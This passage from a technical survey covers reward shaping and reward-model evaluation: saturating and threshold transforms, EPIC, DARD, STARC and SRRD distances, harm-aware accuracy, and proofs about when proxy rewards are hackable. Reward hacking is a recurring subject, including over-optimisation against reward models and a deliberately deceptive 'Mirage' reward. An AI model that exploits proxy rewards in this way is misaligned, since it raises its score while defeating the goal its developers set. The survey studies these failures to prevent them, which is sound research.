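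Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's estimated preference for the new answer tracked the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, the estimate kept rising while the win rate fell. At 0.8 the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, almost two-thirds of its maximum, so the incentive to raise the score further fades slowly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that reshaping rewards cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation and recommends combining it with limits on how far the policy drifts.

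### Ranks in place of scores

A transformation can also discard the distances between scores. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each answer's score with the probability that the answer beats a fresh one from the starting policy, counting a tie as half a win. An answer at the 70th percentile gets 0.7, whatever the original scale. The transformed score rises steeply where the starting policy's scores are crowded together and barely rises beyond its best answers. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses ranks so that a single penalty setting for extra computing time works across different tasks.

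With a KL penalty, maximising this rank is the same as maximising the win rate against the starting policy. But Balashankar and colleagues show that the best transformation depends on how people will use the model. If a user samples several answers and keeps the best, training should favour a policy that sometimes gives an excellent answer. If an attacker looks for the worst of several answers, training should favour one that rarely gives a bad answer. Choosing the transformation to suit the sampling method improved win rates under that method by up to 3–8%.

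### Why a threshold can beat the true reward

Even an error-free reward model may not give the best training signal for a KL-limited policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a model that answers a political question with a slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\lambda=1$, training on those values raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, because the KL penalty preserves much of the original bias. Training on scores of 0 and 3 instead would raise it to 69%.

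They treat the choice of scores as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses scores between 0 and a bound $B$, and the follower is the KL-penalised policy $\pi$ that results. If $r_U$ is the true reward and $U$ its average under that policy, raising the score of answer $y$ changes $U$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial r(y)}=\frac1\lambda\,\pi(y)\,\big[r_U(y)-U\big]$$

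This rate is the answer's probability times its advantage, so it is positive for answers better than the average and negative for worse ones. The best scores are therefore $B$ for every answer whose true reward is above a threshold and 0 for every answer below it. The threshold equals the average true reward of the policy these scores produce.

Three answers show the difference from simply stretching the scale. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $B=3$:

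| True reward of the answer | Starting policy | Trained on scores 0, 1.5, 3 | Trained on scores 0, 0, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 15% | 21% |
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 51% | 69% |
| Average true reward | 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.48 |

The middle answer falls below the threshold of 1.48, so it gets no reward. With a tighter bound of $B=1$, the best average is 0.81. The middle answer lies above that, so both of the better answers get the full reward.

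The threshold is the best choice when the range of scores is limited. When the KL distance from the starting policy is limited instead, the true reward multiplied by a suitable scale gives the highest average. In the example, the threshold policy has a KL distance of 1.0. Multiplying the true reward by about 1.9 gives an average of 1.56 at the same distance, though the scaled scores span 3.9 points instead of 3.

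A hard threshold is also fragile. A small error near the threshold can switch an answer's reward on or off. *SPHERE* (2026), which trains a model to remix music, points out that a sample just below a threshold gets the same zero as one far below, and uses smooth curves instead. Wang, Lin and colleagues do something similar with

$$r_{\mathrm{soft}}=B\,\sigma\big(\alpha\,(r_U-m)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the steepness and $m$ is the threshold, which they estimate for each prompt from ten sampled answers. The curve resembles Fu and colleagues' sigmoid, but with its own centre, height and steepness.

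Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping similar scores together, an approach that lies between a threshold and a smooth curve. This turns the reward into a step function, which removes meaningless differences between similar scores but keeps large ones.

### Tests of the threshold at inference time

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the soft threshold by using scores from a reward model to influence the choice of each token as Qwen3-8B or Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote its answer. This did not require retraining the language models. They used both ARGS, which scores candidate tokens directly, and controlled decoding, which trains a small network to predict the final score.

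The soft threshold gave the highest average reward in all six comparisons, usually by a small margin. With Qwen3-8B and ARGS on prompts from Reddit, for example, the average was 3.26 with raw scores and 3.40 with the threshold. On average, GPT-4 rated the threshold's answers as equal to or better than those from raw scores in 66.8% of comparisons, those from Minmax in 69.6% and those from Meanstd in 66.7%. These figures overstate the advantage because ties count as successes, so two equally good methods could both score above 50%. The study did not test the method in reinforcement learning.

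The position of the threshold mattered. In the same setup, placing the threshold at the average score of the sampled answers gave 3.30, and a plain cap gave 3.29. With controlled decoding, the cap gave 2.96, lower than the 3.10 from raw scores, probably because the cap erased real differences between good answers.

Bounding the scores did help against reward hacking. When Wang, Lin and colleagues gave the raw scores more influence over the choice of tokens, the average score rose while the win-or-tie rate against the unmodified model fell below 40%. Capping each token's score at 2 prevented this. Adding random noise to the scores barely affected the soft threshold, but such noise does not depend on the answer's content, so a policy cannot learn to exploit it as it can a systematic error.

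### When saturation is worth its cost

Saturation removes most of the incentive to pursue extreme scores. Under the sigmoid, raising an answer from 4 to 6 points above the reference adds only 0.016 to its reward. If those two points were a real improvement, training does little to reinforce it. The low reward variance also makes the objective flat among good answers. GRPO's normalisation can widen the gap again, but it can also amplify any errors that the sigmoid had suppressed.

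Accuracy also matters most at the top of the scale. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-scoring answers, and that a reward model able to rank excellent answers correctly is enough to guide training. Saturation limits the damage from errors in the high scores, but it also discards the most useful information when those scores are accurate.

One way to choose is to work out the average true quality of answers with a given score. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error. In the first case below, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for every answer. In the second, the standard deviation is 5 for one answer in a hundred and 0.5 for the rest.

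| Score | Average quality, all errors small | Average quality, a few large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

When all errors in the reward score are small, quality keeps rising in proportion to the score, so squashing only loses information. When a few errors are large, the score is a good guide to quality up to about 3, but nearly every answer that scores 6 does so because of an error. A ceiling near 3 then removes most of the incentive to look for such answers.

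Saturation can help even without such outliers, if scores are less reliable for mediocre answers than for good ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which only answers of middling quality have scoring errors, and these errors average zero at each level of quality. Selecting for higher and higher scores then drives the average quality of the selected answers back to zero.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a similar pattern when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones have more widely spread scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly

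$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of the correct ($c$) and incorrect ($w$) answers' scores. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this is about 7 samples if the means differ by 1 and about 3,000 if they differ by 2. A strictly increasing transformation cannot help best-of-N sampling here, because the same answer still wins. It can help a KL-limited policy by reducing the extra weight that the highest scores receive.

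A monotone transformation cannot move an overrated answer below an accurately scored one, because it preserves the order of the scores. Correcting the order requires information about each answer beyond its score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for reward models that output an uncertainty estimate with each score. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the corrected score is the mean minus the variance divided by $2\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, a score of 5 with a standard deviation of 2 becomes 3, while a score of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes about 3.9, which reverses their order. The correction depends on the reward model assigning high uncertainty to the answers it overrates.

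## How to measure the difference between two reward functions

Rescaling and squashing can produce many versions of a reward function, so a developer needs a way to measure how much a new version differs from the old one. Skalse and colleagues point out that the obvious method, subtracting one set of rewards from the other and measuring the size of the difference, doesn't reliably show whether the two rank policies similarly. Multiplying a reward by ten can produce a large difference without changing how it ranks any policies, while a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

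Another method is to train a policy on each reward function and compare the results. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method. It takes a lot of compute, and a bad policy may result from the training rather than the reward. It can also miss errors. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy still goes to A, so the reward looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

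Several groups have therefore developed distances that need no trained policy. They share a recipe:

1. Canonicalise each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard version that is the same however the designer shaped the original.
2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its own size, so that scale makes no difference.
3. Compare the two normalised functions.

### EPIC and a small example

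Gleave and colleagues' distance is called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It canonicalises a reward function $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. Raising the potential of state $s$ lowers the first term and raises $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount. The term $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ cancels the potential of $s'$ in the same way, and the last term removes what remains.

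EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to the Pearson distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so this step also normalises the rewards.

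Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between a hall and a kitchen, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The kitchen reward is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen. The shaped reward adds potential-based shaping to the kitchen reward, with a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. The entry reward is 1 only for entering the kitchen from the hall. Each cell in the table gives the original reward, followed by the canonical one.

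| Step | Kitchen reward | Shaped reward | Entry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.5 | 0 → −0.275 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 → 0.5 | 10 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.275 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 → −0.5 | −10 → −0.5 | 0 → 0.225 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 → 0.5 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → −0.225 |

For example, the shaped reward averages 5 for steps from the hall, −5 for steps from the kitchen and 0 overall. The canonical value of moving from the hall to the kitchen is therefore $10+0.9\times(-5)-5-0=0.5$.

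By Euclidean distance, the kitchen reward is 13.5 from the shaped reward and only 1 from the entry reward. EPIC reverses the order. If all four steps are equally common in the sample, the kitchen reward has a correlation of 1 with the shaped reward and 0.10 with the entry reward, so the EPIC distances are 0 and 0.67. The distance of 0.67 reflects a real difference in behaviour, because the best policy under the entry reward keeps walking in and out of the kitchen. Starting from the hall, it collects only 5.3 of the 10 points available under the kitchen reward.

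Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of optimising reward $R_B$ instead of $R_A$, measured by $R_A$, is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $\|R_A\|_2$ is the overall size of the reward. $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it is too loose to predict the actual loss. In the kitchen example, the bound is several hundred points, although no policy can lose more than 10.

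### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for transitions that may never occur. Gleave and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. This causes a problem for learned rewards, because the reward model's training data contains no such transitions. Its scores for them are therefore arbitrary, and EPIC averages them into every canonical value.

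Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw likely next states:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The last term can still pair states that aren't neighbours, since $S''$ follows $s'$ rather than $S'$, but both are close to the transition from $s$ to $s'$. In simulations of navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards better than EPIC did.

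Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's canonical reward is not in general a shaped version of the original, so the two may rank policies differently. They also construct an example in which the DARD distance is positive between two reward functions that rank all policies identically. In the example, three states form a loop, and both available actions lead to the next state. The two reward functions are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD.

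### STARC and worst-case regret

EPIC's bound is not only loose but also depends on the size of the individual rewards, which is a poor measure of how much return is at stake. The shaped reward in the kitchen example is ten times as large as the kitchen reward, so its bound is ten times as high, although the gap between the best and worst policies is 10 points in both cases. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured relative to this gap. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way. It gives no lower bound either, because two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically in every environment.

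Their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), applies the recipe to all three of the changes that preserve the policy ordering: scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states. One way to canonicalise is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random, and compute

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's own probabilities. This is simply the advantage of action $a$ under $\pi$. STARC then divides the result by its norm and measures the distance between the two normalised functions.

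In the kitchen example, a random policy is equally likely to go to either room, so this formula gives the same canonical values as EPIC. With Euclidean norms, the distance between the kitchen and entry rewards is 1.34, exactly twice the EPIC value, on a scale from 0 to 2. The two methods differ when actions have random outcomes. In the earlier gamble with two rooms, STARC gives a distance of zero between a reward function that gives 1 in both rooms and one that gives 0 in one room and 2 in the other, while EPIC gives a nonzero distance.

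Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Skalse and colleagues prove that if $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for a constant $U$ that does not depend on the rewards. They also prove the reverse: some such pair of policies loses at least $L$ times the same product, for another positive constant $L$. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only within constant factors.

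The bound covers any pair of policies, not just the optimal ones, which matters when training stops early. Under the entry reward, walking to the kitchen and staying there has a return of 1, as does a policy that leaves the hall with an 11% chance at each step and always comes straight back. Under the kitchen reward, the first policy has a return of 10 and the second has a return of 1. Using the entry reward to choose between them could therefore lose 9 points, compared with 4.7 for the policy that is optimal under the entry reward.

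Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For instance, if actions have no effect on what happens, all policies may earn the same reward, which would make regret zero. STARC avoids this problem because it is defined for one environment at a time, but a developer must recompute the distance when the environment changes.

### How well the distances predict regret

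Skalse and colleagues compared 223 combinations of canonical form and norms on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with Euclidean norms. Replacing the Euclidean norms with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm could matter more than the choice of canonical form. For example, EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 when paired with norms based on the largest single value.

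Random environments may not resemble real tasks, and distances are harder to estimate in large environments. In a simulated arm with continuous states, the estimated STARC distance between the standard reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact negative of the standard reward. The order is right, but the individual values mean little on their own. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are too high because the method adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase the total.

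When rewards are learned, the choice of transitions can determine the result. Gleave and colleagues trained reward functions for a maze in several ways, then trained new policies on them. They also wrote a deceptive reward, Mirage, that equals the true reward except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, and the policies' true returns in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

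| Reward function | Distance, random policy's transitions | Distance, random and expert policies' transitions | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
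| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned rewards with a small distance led to good policies, even in the maze not used to measure the distance. But the problem with Mirage showed up only when the distance was measured on the mixture. On a random policy's transitions, Mirage's distance was close to zero because a random policy rarely reaches the deceptive spot. On an expert policy's transitions, it was 0.00005 because an expert almost never goes there.

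The rewards learned from demonstrations had a related defect. The method trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. The rewards were apparently adequate in the states the first policies visited but wrong elsewhere.

### Comparing rewards from few transitions

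A developer often has only a sample of recorded rewards and cannot query the function elsewhere. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has 10,000 pairs of states, though a system that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. Most of the terms in EPIC's averages are then missing, so the potentials no longer cancel.

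Missing transitions made EPIC unreliable in a test case with eight states, where the correct canonical value is 0. EPIC always gave 0 when every transition was sampled, but its values had a standard deviation of 2.8 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.4 when 77% were missing. The unshaped reward was 1, so the leftover shaping outweighed it.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes averages over the states that actually follow one another in the sample, then adds four terms to cancel the potentials this leaves behind:

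$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s')={}&R(s,a,s')-\bar R(s,S_2)\\&+\gamma\big[\bar R(s',S_1)-\bar R(S_2,S_6)+\bar R(S_3,S_6)-\bar R(S_3,S_4)\big]\\&+\gamma^2\big[\bar R(S_1,S_5)-\bar R(S_4,S_5)\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the average reward for moving from $X$ to $Y$ with a random action. $S_1$ follows $s'$, and $S_2$ follows $s$. $S_3$ and $S_4$ are the starting and next states across the whole sample. $S_5$ follows $S_1$, and $S_6$ follows $S_2$. In the terms that pair $S_3$ with $S_6$ and $S_4$ with $S_5$, the second state may not follow the first, but the sample is likely to contain at least some of the transitions these terms use.

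If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the leftover shaping relative to the reward is at most $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. This assumes that the sample contains nearly all transitions of the kind the environment naturally produces. These are only upper limits, so SRRD may not have the smallest error in every case.

In two simulated worlds, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled rewards from a function and a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the system could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation computed without a canonical form. The researchers also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward function, in 28 combinations of task and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC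 in 22 combinations and than DARD in 24, usually by a few percentage points.

They did not include STARC in these tests, objecting that it needs a value function and that estimating one can take about as much computing as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues had already argued that the value function can be computed for any fixed policy, so no policy has to be optimised. It remains unclear which method is more accurate on a sparse sample.

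### What these distances leave out

All these distances deliberately ignore some differences that affect how fast a policy learns. Canonicalising removes potential shaping, so the original, well-shaped and backwards rewards in the five-state corridor are all at distance zero from one another. Normalising removes scale, so the two reward functions in the earlier example with two answers are also at distance zero, although policy gradient learns nearly ten times faster from one than from the other.

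A large distance from the true reward does not imply slow learning either. In Shang and colleagues' example with five answers, the proxy that gives the mediocre answer the lowest score has an EPIC distance of 0.41 from the true reward, if all answers count equally. Yet the policy reaches the best answer thousands of times sooner with this proxy than with the true reward.

EPIC and STARC therefore measure differences in the goals that reward functions specify, not in how hard the functions are to optimise. They can be used to check whether a change of representation has altered the goal, but not to choose among representations that pass this check.

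### Ranking accuracy and whose answers it covers

Developers of reward models for language models mostly use ranking accuracy instead. A test example often contains one preferred answer $y^+$ and several rejected ones, $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$, and the model gets it right only if it scores the preferred answer highest. With three rejected answers, random scoring would be right 25% of the time. The test requires only people's preferences, not a numerical true reward.

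Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, while EPIC and STARC ignore only their overall scale. The compressed reward model from the Pythia experiment illustrates the difference. It multiplies the true scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, but still ranks every pair correctly. If the true scores are equally spread on both halves, its EPIC-style distance from the true reward, after subtracting each prompt's average score, is 0.38. The compression changes which policies rank highest, because success on half of the prompts adds almost nothing to a policy's total score.

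Accuracy also depends on where the test answers come from. In the same experiment, one reward model was trained only on the policy's own answers and another only on the dataset's answers, and each was more accurate than the other on the source it was trained on. A test on the dataset would therefore favour the model that is less accurate on what the policy writes. But a test on the starting policy's answers may contain none of the new answers that the policy produces later. As with Mirage, the safest test set probably mixes several sources.

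### Counting only the harmful errors

Shang and colleagues adapted ranking accuracy to their finding that answers scoring below the policy's average seldom gain probability. Let $\bar V(x)$ be the average score that the reward model $r$ gives to the policy's answers to prompt $x$, estimated from a sample. Over a test set $\mathcal S$, their harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{\mathcal S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\big\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

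Suppose the policy's average score is 2, the preferred answer scores 0.5 and a rejected one scores 1. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would push the policy away from both answers. If the rejected answer scores 3, both measures count this as an error.

Because of this leniency, the measure does not penalise a reward model for giving a low score to the preferred answer when it is the best one available, even though the low score prevents the policy from learning it. A reward model that scores every answer in the test set below the policy's average would get 100% even if it ranked them all backwards.

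To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. They checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted the ranking of the gains in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted it better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

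Even so, every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation must be about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance at the 5% level, so the ordering of the measures is uncertain for any single language model. Similar trends on other prompts and with a GPT judge make the ordering somewhat more credible. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark, was a much worse predictor of the gains than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any such measure to work well.

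### Looking at the landscape directly

One can try to assess how hard a reward is to optimise by plotting its objective landscape. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues did this for a simulated humanoid in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). They moved a partly trained policy's parameters along the direction of the next training step and along a random direction, and measured the average reward at each point. The surface was fairly smooth when they used very many samples per point, but with the number usual in training at the time, it was so jagged that good and bad points were indistinguishable.

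The gradient estimates were just as noisy. Training typically used about 2,000 steps of experience to estimate each gradient. Ilyas and colleagues compared such estimates with one based on ten million steps and found that they agreed little, and sometimes not at all, even while the policy was improving.

These experiments used older algorithms and small networks, but the warning applies to any comparison of two reward functions. A jagged plot may show a rough landscape or just too few samples. With enough samples, plots of a reward and its potential-shaped version differ only by a constant height, so any other difference is noise, though that noise also affects training. Software that fits the vertical axis to the data hides differences in scale. A plot also covers only two directions around one policy, whereas a language model has billions of parameters and moves a long way during training.

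### Retuning before comparing

The most direct test is to train on each reward and compare how long training takes, but the result depends on the training settings. With plain gradient steps, multiplying the step size by ten has the same effect as multiplying the reward by ten. In the example with two answers, the slower reward therefore catches up with the faster one if its step size is raised from 1 to 10. A comparison at one fixed step size partly measures how well each reward suits that step size.

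In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) mapped how the best reward weights depend on the training settings in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms for distance, speed and tilt. They paired one training setting with one weight, tried 100 values of each, and trained ten times at every combination, repeating this for several pairs. The best weight for distance changed greatly with the training settings, while the best weight for speed changed less and the best weight for tilt hardly changed.

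They then tuned the weights, the settings or both on four tasks, using PPO and another algorithm, SAC. They judged every policy by a separate measure of success, such as landing time or distance walked, so that they could compare policies trained on different rewards. The table gives median results for some of these runs.

| Task and algorithm | Nothing tuned | Reward weights tuned | Training settings tuned | Both tuned |
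|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, PPO (lower is better) | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wiping a table, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

On the humanoid task, tuning the reward weights helped more than tuning the algorithm's settings when the algorithm was SAC, but less when it was PPO. Researchers who tested only one of these algorithms could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how much the reward matters. Tuning the weights and settings together brought significant gains on the humanoid and wiping tasks, and on the other tasks it mostly matched the better result from tuning only one of them.

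A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the settings separately for each reward function, with equal effort. This is practical for small simulations, where Dierkes and colleagues used the equivalent of 80 to 133 full training runs per search. Shang and colleagues tested 52 combinations of language model and reward model, and 80 runs for each would come to 4,160. Readers of published comparisons of reward models usually cannot rule out that some of the differences come from the settings.

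### What a joint measure would have to include

A measure of both the goal and the difficulty would need the starting policy and the training method as inputs, as well as the two reward functions. One candidate is the rate at which a small step on the proxy raises the true reward. If each answer has its own logit, that rate is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,A_{\text{true}}(y)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(y)$$

where $A_{\text{true}}$ and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ are the advantages under the two rewards. The rate is high when the rewards agree about likely answers and the proxy gives those answers well-separated scores. Unlike EPIC and STARC, it falls by a factor of ten when the proxy's scores shrink by ten.

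This measure can still be a very poor guide to a whole training run. In the example with five answers, the rate at the start is 0.23 for training on the true reward and −0.009 for training on the proxy, even though the proxy ends up thousands of times faster. Training on the proxy first makes the mediocre answer a little less likely, which slightly lowers the true reward, and the benefit comes later. A joint measure would have to follow the policy throughout training and account for sampling noise, any normalisation of scores and the strength of the KL penalty.

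A practical way to compare a proxy reward with the true reward is to measure the distance between them and also do short training runs from the actual starting policy. If the distance is small on a broad set of transitions but the policy barely improves, the problem is probably optimisation. If the proxy reward rises and the true reward does not, the proxy probably misscores the answers that the policy has moved towards, regardless of the distance measured beforehand.

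## Why a reward that is easier to climb can be easier to game

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al.) defines a proxy reward as hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected proxy return but lower the expected true return, and as unhackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may still give the same expected return to two policies whose expected true returns differ.

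Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 for each. Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2, so cleaning more rooms is better under both rewards, and the simplification is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same simplification is hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is worth more to the owner than cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2.5 together), but the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the other two rooms.

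Even the safe version is safe only if the robot never acts at random. If the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the attic, and has a one-in-five chance each day of also cleaning the bedroom, earns a higher average proxy reward, 1.2, but a lower average true reward, 1.3.

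### Only equivalent proxies are safe for every policy

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank the policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. The proof is short if the system may toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies:

1. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward treats all policies alike. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both.
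2. Tossing a weighted coin between these two gives a range of mixtures, from worst to best. Any other policy has the same true return as one of these mixtures and the same proxy return as one of them.
3. If those are two different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the proxy is hackable.
4. They must therefore be the same mixture for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

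The same result holds for policies that randomise independently at each step, though the proof is longer. It also holds when we consider only policies with near-optimal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Language models sample their words at random, so the theorem matters for them. Scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states are safe because they preserve the whole ranking of policies. Partial credit and thresholds usually change it. Suppose three neighbouring positions have true rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and a threshold turns these into proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. Staying in the middle scores 0.4 under the true reward and 1 under the proxy. Moving left or right with equal chance scores an average of 0.55 under the true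 reward and 0.5 under the proxy, so moving is better than staying under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

The theorem does not show how much harm follows, which depends on the policies a proxy leads to. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that training would never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters if the proxy undervalues that policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy does well or badly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward among all policies from the gap that optimisation encounters.

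### Mixing a little value into the reward

A common way to speed up learning is to pay for reaching promising states. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small payment of this kind can make the worst policy look best. Their example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the system tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability at each step.
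- The next state is an instrumental goal, meaning something useful only as a means to an end. It has a reward of −1, and the system can stay there or move on.
- The last state is the terminal goal, which is what the designer actually wants. It has a large reward $M$, and the system then returns to the common state.

The aim is to maximise the average reward per step. With $M=20$ and a 1/50 chance per step of leaving the common state, a full cycle lasts 52 steps on average, 50 of them in the common state, and earns $20-1=19$. The best policy keeps cycling and averages $19/52\approx0.365$, while the worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, averaging $-1$.

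The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.27 and the terminal goal 19.63. Marklund and colleagues define a proxy that mixes the two:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$ is the share of value. Scaling the proxy or adding a constant to it makes no difference here.

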